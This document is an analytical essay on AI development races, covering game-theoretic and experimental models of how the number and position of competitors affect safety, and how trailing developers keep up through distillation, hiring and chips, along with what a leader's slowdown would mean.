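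The effect of hidden capabilities seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing more about rivals raised the danger. In Armstrong's model, teams race only once, so a team can use the information only to decide how much to skimp on safety. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use it to detect cheating. Since real developers compete repeatedly, keeping them ignorant of each other's progress seems unwise unless the next breakthrough will decide the race.

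Experiments on oligopoly, a market with only a few firms, show how quickly restraint can disappear as firms are added. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (2004), Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler set up laboratory markets of two to five firms, with each participant deciding how much one firm produced. Higher total output lowered the price for everyone, so the firms could all earn more if they all produced less. Pairs of firms sometimes did this. Groups of three tended to produce the amount that theory predicts when each firm pursues only its own profit. Groups of four or five never limited their output together, and a few produced almost as much as they would have under perfect competition.

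If the same held for AI, restraint without a formal agreement would already be difficult among the three to six companies near the frontier. The firms' incentives are similar in the two cases, although customers benefit when oligopolists fail to cooperate and everyone may suffer when AI developers do. But fear of a shared disaster could make AI developers more willing to hold back than the participants in these markets, who had only profits to protect.

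### Simulated populations of developers

In the models so far, each player works out its best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead simulates a population of development teams that tend to copy whichever teams are doing well. Groups of *N* teams race for a large prize. A safe team pays for precautions, while an unsafe team skips them and moves *s* times as fast, but with a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its earnings.

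In a short race, the prize matters far more than any income along the way. If every team is unsafe, the teams share the prize *s* times as quickly but keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. So when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*, the teams are better off all being safe than all being unsafe, however many there are.

Safe behaviour spreads by imitation only under a stricter condition:

*p* > 1 − 1 / (*N* × *H* × *s*)

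Here *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*N*. The condition gets stricter as *N* grows because a single unsafe team beats any number of safe ones, so safe teams win a share only when every team is safe.

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, all the teams would be better off with safety once the risk of a setback exceeds 33 per cent. But safe behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds 78 per cent with two teams, or 94 per cent with five. With ten teams, the formula gives 98 per cent. When the risk is between 33 per cent and the higher threshold, the teams end up racing even though they would all prefer not to. This range widens mostly between two teams and five, since the higher threshold can't exceed 100 per cent.

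These percentages don't show how much risk is acceptable, because Han and colleagues judge outcomes only by what the teams earn. By that measure, they treat a 30 per cent chance of disaster as worth accepting to move 1.5 times as fast. They found that the limits for short races stay the same if a disaster also wipes out safe rivals' earnings, but the model doesn't include anyone outside the race.

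In long races, where income along the way matters more than the prize, extra teams also reduce each team's share of a fixed market, while each still pays the full cost of its own precautions. If the market is worth 6 per round, precautions cost 1 per team and nobody checks for unsafe work, two teams are better off both working safely once the setback risk exceeds 33 per cent. For five teams the threshold is 83 per cent, and six would spend the entire market on precautions. This result depends on each team repeating the same safety work. If developers shared their methods, the total cost wouldn't have to grow with their number.

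In Han's model, every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated up to about a thousand developers on networks where each races only against its neighbours. Giving every developer four neighbours made little difference. But when a few developers had very many connections and most had few, unsafe behaviour became less common under almost all the conditions tested.

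The best-connected developers, or hubs, were especially influential. Cimpeanu and colleagues replaced some of them with developers that always played safe. In long races, replacing just the largest hub usually led the whole population to play safe, even when the developers would have earned more by taking risks.

The finding that a few careful hubs, or highly connected developers, can make a crowded race safer rests on a questionable feature of the simulation. Hubs compete in more races, so they earn more, and others copy them because they look successful. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of connections, the benefit largely disappeared. It is also far from clear that a trailing AI company would imitate a rich leader's caution when it could use the opportunity to catch up.

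### Races played by people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a race of this kind into a game for two people. In each round, both players choose Safe, which moves them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moves them one and a half. Unsafe also pays more in that round, whatever the other player does. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever is ahead at the end wins a prize, but the more often they chose Unsafe, the more likely they are to lose everything.

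Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. In an analysis they had not planned, the most reliable predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. A rival's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose Unsafe next. If players reacted the same way in larger groups, each additional player would be another whose Unsafe choice could lead the others to choose Unsafe, but the experiment did not include larger groups.

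*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to up to five companies. Two small OpenAI language models played 180 races with three, four or five companies, and in each race the same model controlled every company. The table shows the share of choices that were Unsafe.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
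| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Both models were most reckless with four companies, and neither became steadily more reckless as the number of companies grew. Pham and colleagues do not claim to have measured the effect of group size, because changing the number of companies also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions. When all the companies chose Safe, each earned 0.33 per round in a group of three, earned nothing in a group of four, and lost 0.2 in a group of five.

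The wording of the instructions also mattered far more than the number of companies. Telling GPT-5.4-nano that its executive was at the bold end of a risk scale, rather than the cautious end, raised its share of Unsafe choices by 98 percentage points. Changing the number of companies shifted that share by less than 11 points for either model.

Language models may not follow the game at all. Pham and colleagues tested whether another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The study is a good reason to be cautious about simulated races, but it gives hardly any evidence about how the number of players affects real ones.

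### Where the shared assumptions fail

The trust calculation assumes that rivals decide independently, but real developers watch each other, share investors and answer to the same governments. Suppose there is an even chance that all rivals will follow a common cue, such as a government order, and that otherwise each decides alone. The *p* needed for a 50 per cent chance of full restraint then falls from 0.84 to 0.72 with five players, and from 0.93 to 0.82 with ten. In this example, ten players who may follow a common cue require slightly less trust in each rival than five who decide independently.

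Similarity between developers can also increase the danger. In Armstrong's model, the teams' capabilities are unrelated, but real developers hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods. This makes their capabilities more similar and narrows the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Under the model's formula, a smaller gap makes the leader less careful, even though no new player has joined.

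In most of these models, a new player is also as strong as the existing ones, but most newcomers to the AI race start well behind. In Armstrong's race with public capabilities, with µ and *e* both equal to 1, a third team as strong as the first two raises the probability of disaster from 67 to 75 per cent. The probability rises to 72 per cent if the third team's maximum capability is half that of the others, and stays at 67 per cent if the third team can never catch the runner-up. A team that far behind may also give up or take desperate risks, but the formula does not account for either possibility.

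Most of the experiments kept players from talking, although companies and governments can negotiate. In a 2012 paper, Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann compared laboratory markets in which firms set prices with and without communication. Talking raised profits whatever the number of firms, and helped medium-sized groups most. The firms kept cooperating after they could no longer talk. The limit of two or three firms that Huck and colleagues found may therefore apply only to restraint reached without talking.

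AI developers already talk publicly about slowing down, as their responses to Amodei's call showed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that more than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Such statements can help if the race is an assurance game but do much less if it is a prisoner's dilemma.

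The assumption of a single prize may matter most. A company that comes third in a growing market can still make a lot of money. In Armstrong's model, this corresponds to low enmity, because losing does a team little harm. With five teams, public capabilities and µ equal to 1, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of disaster from 83 to 67 per cent. Removing three of the five teams instead would reduce it by no more. Five companies selling to the same customers may therefore be no more dangerous than two governments that each expect the winner to dominate the loser.

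## When trailing competitors give up and when they gamble

A competitor that has fallen behind can stop spending money on a race it will probably lose, although in most of the models so far every player stays in until somebody wins. A race with many entrants may therefore have only a few that are still competing. A trailing competitor can also cut corners in the hope of catching up, which could make a weak player more dangerous than the leader.

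### How a small lead can end a race

Economists have studied the first option in patent races, where several firms pay for research but only the first to make a discovery profits from it. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes a model of two firms whose chances of success grow with experience. One firm alone would expect to make a profit, but if both stayed until the discovery, both would expect to lose money. One firm starts slightly earlier, so it always has more experience.

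Under these conditions the later firm quits immediately, even if it is only a day behind. A firm with enough experience is so likely to succeed soon that it would rather stay than quit, even with a rival still in the race. The leader reaches this point first, while the follower would still expect to lose money by staying and so would have to quit. Both firms can foresee this from the start, so the follower quits without spending anything, even though with luck it might have won the patent.

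This result requires that the follower can never become the favourite. When Fudenberg and colleagues allowed the follower to overtake, which they call leapfrogging, both firms could compete for a while if they began close enough together. A follower can leapfrog if research has several stages and it happens to finish the first before the leader, or if the leader finds out too late how hard the follower is working.

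The model for the second case is a race with a fixed number of steps, in which each firm sees its rival's progress one period late. In every period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Two firms that are level near the finish both hurry. A follower one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes hurries. A follower two or more steps behind always quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period.

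Suppose the patent is worth 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader takes one step and the follower takes two, they tie and each has an even chance of getting the patent. If both take two, the leader wins. If the leader always took one step, the follower would take two. If the leader always took two, the follower would quit, and the leader would be wasting money on the second step. Both firms therefore have to be unpredictable. The leader takes one step 60 per cent of the time, the follower quits 60 per cent of the time, and the follower's expected profit is zero.

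A more valuable patent makes the leader hurry more often in this position, but it has no effect once the gap is two steps or more. With better information, followers quit at smaller gaps. If firms see each other's progress twice as often, a follower quits when it is more than half a step behind.

AI developers often keep their best models private for months, so their rivals learn of their progress late. This secrecy can help keep trailing companies in the race, because they may not realize how far behind they are. More openness would help companies detect a broken agreement, but it could also persuade some trailing companies to give up.

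### Contests in which the third player stays out

Economists often model races with more than two players as all-pay auctions, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins the prize. The bids can stand for research spending. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, worked out how players bid when each knows what the prize is worth to the others. A difference in ability has the same effect as a difference in value, so a company that must spend twice as much as a rival for the same progress is in the same position as one that values the prize half as much.

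If the values all differ, only the two players with the highest values bid, a result the economists Arye Hillman and John Riley had already formulated. Suppose the prize is worth 10 to A, 8 to B and 6 to C. A picks a bid at random between 0 and 8. B bids nothing 20 per cent of the time and otherwise does the same as A. If C bid 4, it would beat A half the time and B 60 per cent of the time, so it would win 30 per cent of the time. A 30 per cent chance of a prize worth 6 is worth 1.8, less than half of the 4 that C would pay. No other bid would be profitable for C either, even if it valued the prize at 7.9.

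The exception is a tie for second place. If the prize is worth 8 to both B and C, one of them may stay out or both may bid. Total spending is about 7.2 if only one of them bids against A, and about 7.0 if both bid in the same way, so having fewer active competitors doesn't guarantee lower total spending.

C stays out because the highest bid always wins. In a lottery contest, by contrast, a player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so even a small bid has some chance. Let *X* be the total that all players spend. A player who values the prize at *v* and spends *x* gets *vx*/*X* − *x* on average. When every player is making its best choice, this player spends

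*x* = *X*(1 − *X*/*v*)

and it stays out if *v* is no greater than *X*. If only A and B compete, *X* is 1/(1/10 + 1/8), or about 4.4. C therefore joins the contest if the prize is worth more than 4.4 to it, and drops out below that.

| Value of the prize to C | A's chance in the lottery | B's chance | C's chance | C's chance in the all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 46% | 32% | 22% | 0% |
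| 6 | 49% | 36% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 | 53% | 41% | 6% | 0% |
| 4 | 56% | 44% | 0% | 0% |

If A and B valued the prize equally, C would stay in the lottery as long as it valued the prize more than half as much as they did.

The lottery and the all-pay auction differ in decisiveness, which is how much a small advantage improves a player's chance of winning. Suppose that chance is proportional to the player's spending raised to some power. A power of one gives the lottery, in which a player that spends twice as much as its only rival wins 67 per cent of the time. With a power of two, it wins 80 per cent. As the power grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction.

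In *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) modelled states racing to use a dangerous military technology and found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. A decisive race may therefore drive out the third player while making the remaining two less careful.

### When a trailing player takes risks

A state that expects a victorious rival to dominate it has more to fear from giving up than a firm in a patent race, which loses only its chance of winning. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a rival's victory is worse for a player with higher enmity, *e*. The next table uses that paper's payoffs and invented chances of winning to show how much enmity it takes to make a player cut corners. In this example, cutting corners improves a player's chance of winning but adds a 10 per cent risk of a disaster that hurts everyone.

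| Position | Chance of winning if careful | Chance if it cuts corners | Cuts corners if *e* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | 50% | 70% | 0.43 |
| Somewhat behind | 5% | 25% | 0.36 |
| Far behind | 0% | 5% | 0.69 |

The player somewhat behind gains the same 20 percentage points from cutting corners as the level player, but it has less to lose because it would probably have been beaten anyway. The player far behind has even less to lose, but it gains too little to take the gamble unless its enmity is great.

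*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), found a similar pattern in a more detailed model. Two states learn about a technology over time, partly by luck, so the laggard may overtake the leader. In each period, each state either deploys the technology or waits until it understands it better. A state that deploys can choose a powerful version or a weaker one it understands better. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of disaster for both states.

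If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard uses a risky version only if it catches up, so closing the gap raises the danger. If enmity is high and the laggard is close enough, it gambles while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. Its willingness to gamble may also push the leader to take more risks. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race, where runners far behind give up, while those slightly closer know they can win only by cutting corners.

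Their model also implies that making a powerful version of the technology a little safer can increase the total danger, because states that had been avoiding it start to use it. Further improvements reliably reduce the danger only beyond a certain level of safety. That level is lower when enmity between rivals is high, so safety research is more likely to help when the race is already hostile.

The size of the gap also affects the leader's caution. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that when states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close drastically reduce safety to win. The first effect can outweigh the second, making a race with public information less risky than one in which states know only their own capabilities. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that, with two teams, public information also lowers risk when capabilities fall within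 a narrow range, but raises it when the range is wide.

A laggard might also agree to give up one kind of technology if the leader shared other discoveries with it. Stafford and Trager (2022) found in *The IAEA Solution* that such a pact is sometimes self-enforcing. When the rewards for technological leadership are high, though, the pact prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

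Firms may also stay in a race that they would all be better off without. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that firms expect to benefit from achieving AGI when there are fewer of them than a critical number, but that above this number they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that leaves a patent race stops losing money, but a firm that leaves this race is still exposed to disasters caused by the others. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less likely to end in catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. The abstract covers the number of firms rather than the gaps between them, so it is weaker evidence about laggards than the two-state models.

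### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han ran their two-person race with people partly to test this idea. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 choices by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant received £2 for taking part and could earn up to £5 more, including £2 for winning the race. A player who always chose Unsafe and then won had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing all their earnings from the race, depending on their group. The table covers choices from the second round onwards.

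| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent group after seeing that people in the other two groups were not behaving as predicted. People in the new group chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to moderate effect. The difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups was less than a tenth as large. A person's willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

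The study's evidence about falling behind is less clear than its title suggests. The effect of a player's position depended on what both players had just done. These figures, calculated from the study's most detailed regression, show how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with each step a player was behind.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step behind |
|---|---|
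| Both Safe | +34% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | +8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | −16% |
| Both Unsafe | −19% |

Players who were behind took more risks than other players if they had just played safe, and fewer if they had not. The 34 per cent figure is barely statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.048), and is not significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that combines all four cases, players who were behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to choose Unsafe.

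The rules also gave losing players a reason to choose Unsafe that was unrelated to catching up. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback, so a player certain to lose could choose Unsafe without risk and earn about three pence more per round. In a real AI race, a developer that came second could still cause a disaster or suffer from one.

The experiment also didn't assign people at random to be ahead or behind. Their positions resulted from earlier choices, so a cautious person with a reckless rival would tend to fall behind. Giving a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start would be a better test. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. Nobody could leave the race and keep their money, so the experiment could test whether trailing players gamble but not whether they give up.

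The participants clearly reacted to their rivals, which even a game with small stakes can show. But we can't use the game to estimate how often a company would skip a safety test, because the participants stood to lose only a few pounds, while companies have boards, regulators and billions of dollars to consider. Older experiments support the general idea somewhat better. In contest studies that Fernández Domingos and Han cite, people often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward, although the results varied with the details of the contest.

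### What keeps trailing AI developers in the race

Cost is the strongest reason for a trailing AI developer to give up. The patent-race result applies when the market can't support everyone trying to enter it, and the cost of a frontier model has been rising severalfold every few years. Inflection, Adept and Character.ai gave up in 2024 before running out of money, much as the theory predicts.

If the first company to build AGI took everything, the contest would resemble an all-pay auction, and a third company would have little reason to keep spending. But losing would also be terrible, so a rival close behind would have more reason to gamble.

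Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is such a prize. They point out that a race needs a finishing line, and that nobody speaks of a race for GDP. If AGI does not allow its owner to dominate everyone else, the losers can carry on and may catch up later.

Second place is already profitable in the AI market, which encourages companies to stay. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* notes that when there are several equal prizes, the number of players who can expect a profit equals the number of prizes. With two equal prizes, a third player, C, also has a reason to compete. If only A and B were bidding, each could win a prize with a bid near zero, so C could outbid either of them with a small bid.

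Government support for a laggard has the same effect as making the prize more valuable to it. In the earlier lottery, a subsidy that raised the prize's value to C from 4 to 6 would bring C back into the contest with a 15 per cent chance of winning. In the all-pay auction, that value would have to reach 8 before C had a reason to bid. A government may also keep paying for security reasons long after a private investor would have stopped.

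Leapfrogging is easier because the rankings are uncertain and copying the leader costs less than leading. The error bands around the leading models' scores overlap, and nobody outside a company knows how good its unreleased models are. Meta regained a place near the top in 2026 after falling well behind, whereas in the simplest patent-race model a firm that stops can never come back.

Large companies currently seem to have stronger reasons to stay in the race than to quit. The start-ups most likely to give up are those without a rich owner or a government behind them. Judging by the models, the most worrying competitor among those that stay is a hostile rival close enough to win by cutting corners. Chinese developers, who are about seven months behind the United States, fit that description better than Mistral, which is much further behind and whose government is an American ally.

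Whether a trailing developer is close enough to gamble depends on how much time it can save by being careless. If it normally tests a model for three months, skipping the tests would take it past a leader two months ahead but not one seven months ahead. If the leader seven months ahead paused for five months while this developer kept its pace, the gap would shrink to two months, and skipping the tests would then put the developer in the lead.

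## How trailing developers keep up, and what happens if leaders slow

When a leader pauses for five months, a follower gains the full five months on it only if the follower can keep up its old pace alone. Part of that pace may come from fast following, which is progress that a trailing developer makes because of the leaders' work. When the leaders stop, the follower eventually has nothing left to follow and slows down too.

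ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who rides close behind another to escape the wind. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparisons have different implications for restraint. The first suggests that if the leaders slowed down, trailing developers could pass them with some extra effort, while the second suggests that if the leaders stopped, trailing developers would stall too.

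### The channels of fast following

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with little computing power can compete, argues that only a follower's own innovations give it a chance of overtaking. Copying a rival's methods or training on its outputs mainly helps a follower catch up, although it then needs a smaller breakthrough to go ahead. The table shows whether each of six channels gives a follower a chance of overtaking or mainly helps it catch up.

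| Channel | What the follower gets | Could it carry the follower past a paused leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A stronger model's outputs to train on | Not by itself |
| Copied methods | Knowledge of what works | Not by itself |
| Hiring | Unpublished know-how | Only if the recruits keep innovating |
| Cheaper data and training environments | Slightly old material at a lower price | Not by itself |
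| Theft of model weights | The leader's model | Yes, if the follower can build on it |
| Rented, smuggled or purchased chips | Capacity for its own research | Yes |

Just knowing that something is possible can help a great deal. A small academic team knew only the outline of the design of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, but came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. The team's version scored about 80 per cent on one accuracy measure, against 90 for the original, and used perhaps half the computing power. Leaders also show followers what is worth building. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who thinks DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

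Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, but they move to leading developers as well as away from them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

Developers also buy expert data and reinforcement-learning environments, which are sets of tasks on which a model can practise and have its attempts scored. According to ChinaTalk, leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest material, and suppliers often sell it to more buyers for far less a few months later, so trailing developers can save money by waiting.

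Theft would be the fastest way for a trailing developer to catch up, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. In a report for the Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) judge that well-resourced groups with state backing can already steal weights and that AI companies can't prevent it. If the stolen model could automate AI research, the thief could use it to train a better one.

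Chips would be just as useful to trailing developers during a pause because, unlike the other channels, they don't convey the leader's discoveries. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Chinese companies buy some of them legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 that fell just under the export limits, and smugglers bring in others. Renting is the largest route. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

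A slowdown could even make more chips available to trailing developers. If American developers used less computing power, the chips' owners would have spare capacity to rent out, though whether Chinese companies could use it would depend on export rules.

### How distillation works

Developers usually train a language model in stages. It first learns from a vast amount of text, and then imitates good solutions to problems. In reinforcement learning, it attempts hard problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how a stronger model can help train a weaker one at every stage. The stronger model can write practice problems and solutions, show its reasoning, remove errors from data, and grade the weaker model's attempts.

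The savings can be large because trial and error takes a lot of computing power. American companies now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. A follower can train on the results instead. One small DeepSeek model went from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

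Developers disagree about how much of the work distillation replaces. Beren, who works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, says in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning. But a better starting point makes reinforcement learning more productive, because a model that can already solve more problems has more successes to learn from.

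Most of what outsiders know about the scale comes from American companies' disclosures. In the first detailed one, which Toner (2026) summarised in testimony to the US Senate, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions with Claude, in breach of its terms of service. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected over 180 million messages in five months, and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

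Those totals don't show how much the followers gained. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the first 16 million interactions contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. CNAS claims that even a third of this would be "orders of magnitude" more than the 6.4 billion tokens of imitation data used for R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model of January 2025. A third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or eight to 21 times as much, which is closer to one order of magnitude. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation can help a laboratory catch up much faster, but he calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described "very mixed".

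### Whether efficiency can offset a tenfold gap

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI's essay considers whether greater efficiency can make up for such a gap. Efficiency gains can do this only if they help the poorer company more than the richer one, because the ratio stays the same if both become twice as efficient.

The followers' own inventions don't clearly pass this test. DeepSeek has produced notable ones, but leaders can copy them, especially when the follower publishes its models. Leaders can also run more experiments, which use most of the computing power at AI companies. OpenAI and Google, which both have many chips, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models.

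Copying methods helps trailing developers keep up only a little, and it takes time. A follower that knew every new method on the day of a release might still need three months to train its own model, and the leader would move further ahead in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research.

Epoch AI finds more support for distillation. DeepSeek trained versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model, on R1's outputs. The table shows their scores on a mathematics contest (AIME) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

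| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model scored about 90 per cent as high as R1 on the contest, while the smallest scored just over a third as high. A follower therefore needs enough computing power to train and run a fairly large model if it is to copy most of a leading model's abilities, so chip controls and defences against distillation reinforce each other.

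The efficiency gains also vary widely between tests. Distillation reduced the initial training needed for a given score several-fold on the science questions, but by orders of magnitude on another mathematics test. Broader evidence suggests a smaller benefit. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they are distilled from. People preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only about 56 per cent of the time, although the mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

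Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If distillation made each of a follower's chips as useful as three to six chips, the gap would shrink from tenfold to between 3.3-fold and 1.7-fold. That range is only illustrative, because the studies measured savings in tokens and parameters, which don't convert neatly into computing power.

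### Thirteen months, less six and a half

The Institute for Progress has tried to express the same effect in months. According to ChinaTalk, it used the past relationship between computing power and capabilities to estimate that a 16-fold computing advantage should put the top American laboratories 13 months ahead of the Chinese ones. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's R1 experiments to estimate that distillation closes 6.5 months of that gap. 80,000 Hours likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

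These numbers fit a simple rule in which each doubling of the computing advantage adds the same amount to the lead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months. For an advantage of *R* times, the lead in months is

*L* = 3.25 × log₂ *R*

A fourfold gain for the followers cuts the lead by two doublings, or 6.5 months, which leaves 6.5 months. That is close to the seven-month average lag Epoch AI has measured.

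The close match offers limited reassurance because the calculation assumes that the old relationship between computing power and capability still holds, and that only distillation makes Chinese developers more efficient than American ones. It also uses total computing power, although only the share used for research improves a developer's models. If American laboratories used half of theirs to serve customers while Chinese laboratories put nearly all of theirs into research, the American advantage in research computing would be eightfold. The expected lead would then be 9.75 months, leaving only about three months for distillation to explain.

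An earlier report from the same institute doesn't fit the rule. Fist and colleagues put the American computing advantage at about tenfold and the lead at about eight months, and they cite an industry estimate that countering distillation could add another seven. The total would be 15 months, but the rule gives 10.8 for a tenfold advantage. Saif Khan, who co-wrote that report, told Hindustan Times that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. The estimates roughly agree on the effect of distillation, but they aren't independent, because they come from overlapping people and partly from the industry.

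ChinaTalk suspects that the channels together are worth somewhat more than 6.5 months. With the two months it adds for unreleased models, an unaided China would be more than 15 months behind, which is further than computing power alone predicts. American developers would then have to use their chips better as well as have more of them. This is possible, since they can run more experiments and pay more for talent.

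### How much of China's progress distillation explains

By the institute's own figures, distillation accounts for a minor part of what Chinese models can do. Without it, the best Chinese models of late 2026 would resemble American ones from late 2025 instead of spring 2026, and Chinese developers would still have made most of their progress since 2023. Hindustan Times also describes much of that progress as homegrown and notes that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the main AI conference.

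CNAS regards distillation as a serious threat but accepts that nobody can measure its effect cleanly. That would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing existing models doesn't isolate the effect either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than on abstract puzzles, but either distillation or a decision to concentrate on useful skills could explain this.

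CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not invest in distillation unless it paid off. That is a good reason to think distillation is worth the money, but it doesn't show that the companies need it. Beren suspects that Chinese labs distil because paying human experts for data is slower and far more expensive, and he thinks China has plenty of experts who could do the work.

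The companies that report distillation have a commercial interest in stopping it. Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, and it claimed in a policy paper that closing loopholes in chip controls and stopping distillation might secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of stating such views more confidently than the facts support. Several Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their gains, according to Tom's Hardware, but they have an obvious interest too. Still, Anthropic probably believes what it says about the threat, because its new defences might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue.

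### Slower training and later releases

ChinaTalk mainly argues that the United States could slow down with less damage to its lead than many people expect. If so, it could regulate its own companies without first reaching an agreement with China. ChinaTalk considers two policies, one that limits what developers can use for research and one that makes them hold finished models back longer.

The first policy could limit computing power or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects it to remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last. The table illustrates this with the rule above, and its last column treats distillation as a constant fourfold gain for the followers.

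| Computing power American developers keep | Advantage over China | Lead without distillation, months | Lead with distillation, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13.0 | 6.5 |
| Three quarters | 12 times | 11.7 | 5.2 |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 | 0 |

Giving up half of their computing power would shorten American developers' lead by a little over three months, which is a quarter of the lead without distillation and half of it with distillation. The zero in the bottom row is too pessimistic, because distillation becomes less useful as the follower approaches the model it is copying. The figures also describe where the lead would eventually settle, so a short restriction would shorten it by less.

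The table does not include what leaders would lose by limiting automated research. Epoch AI expects that within a few years, companies with more chips will be able to widen their lead by running more AI systems on their own research. Leaders that agreed not to do this would give up that future advantage as well as part of their current lead.

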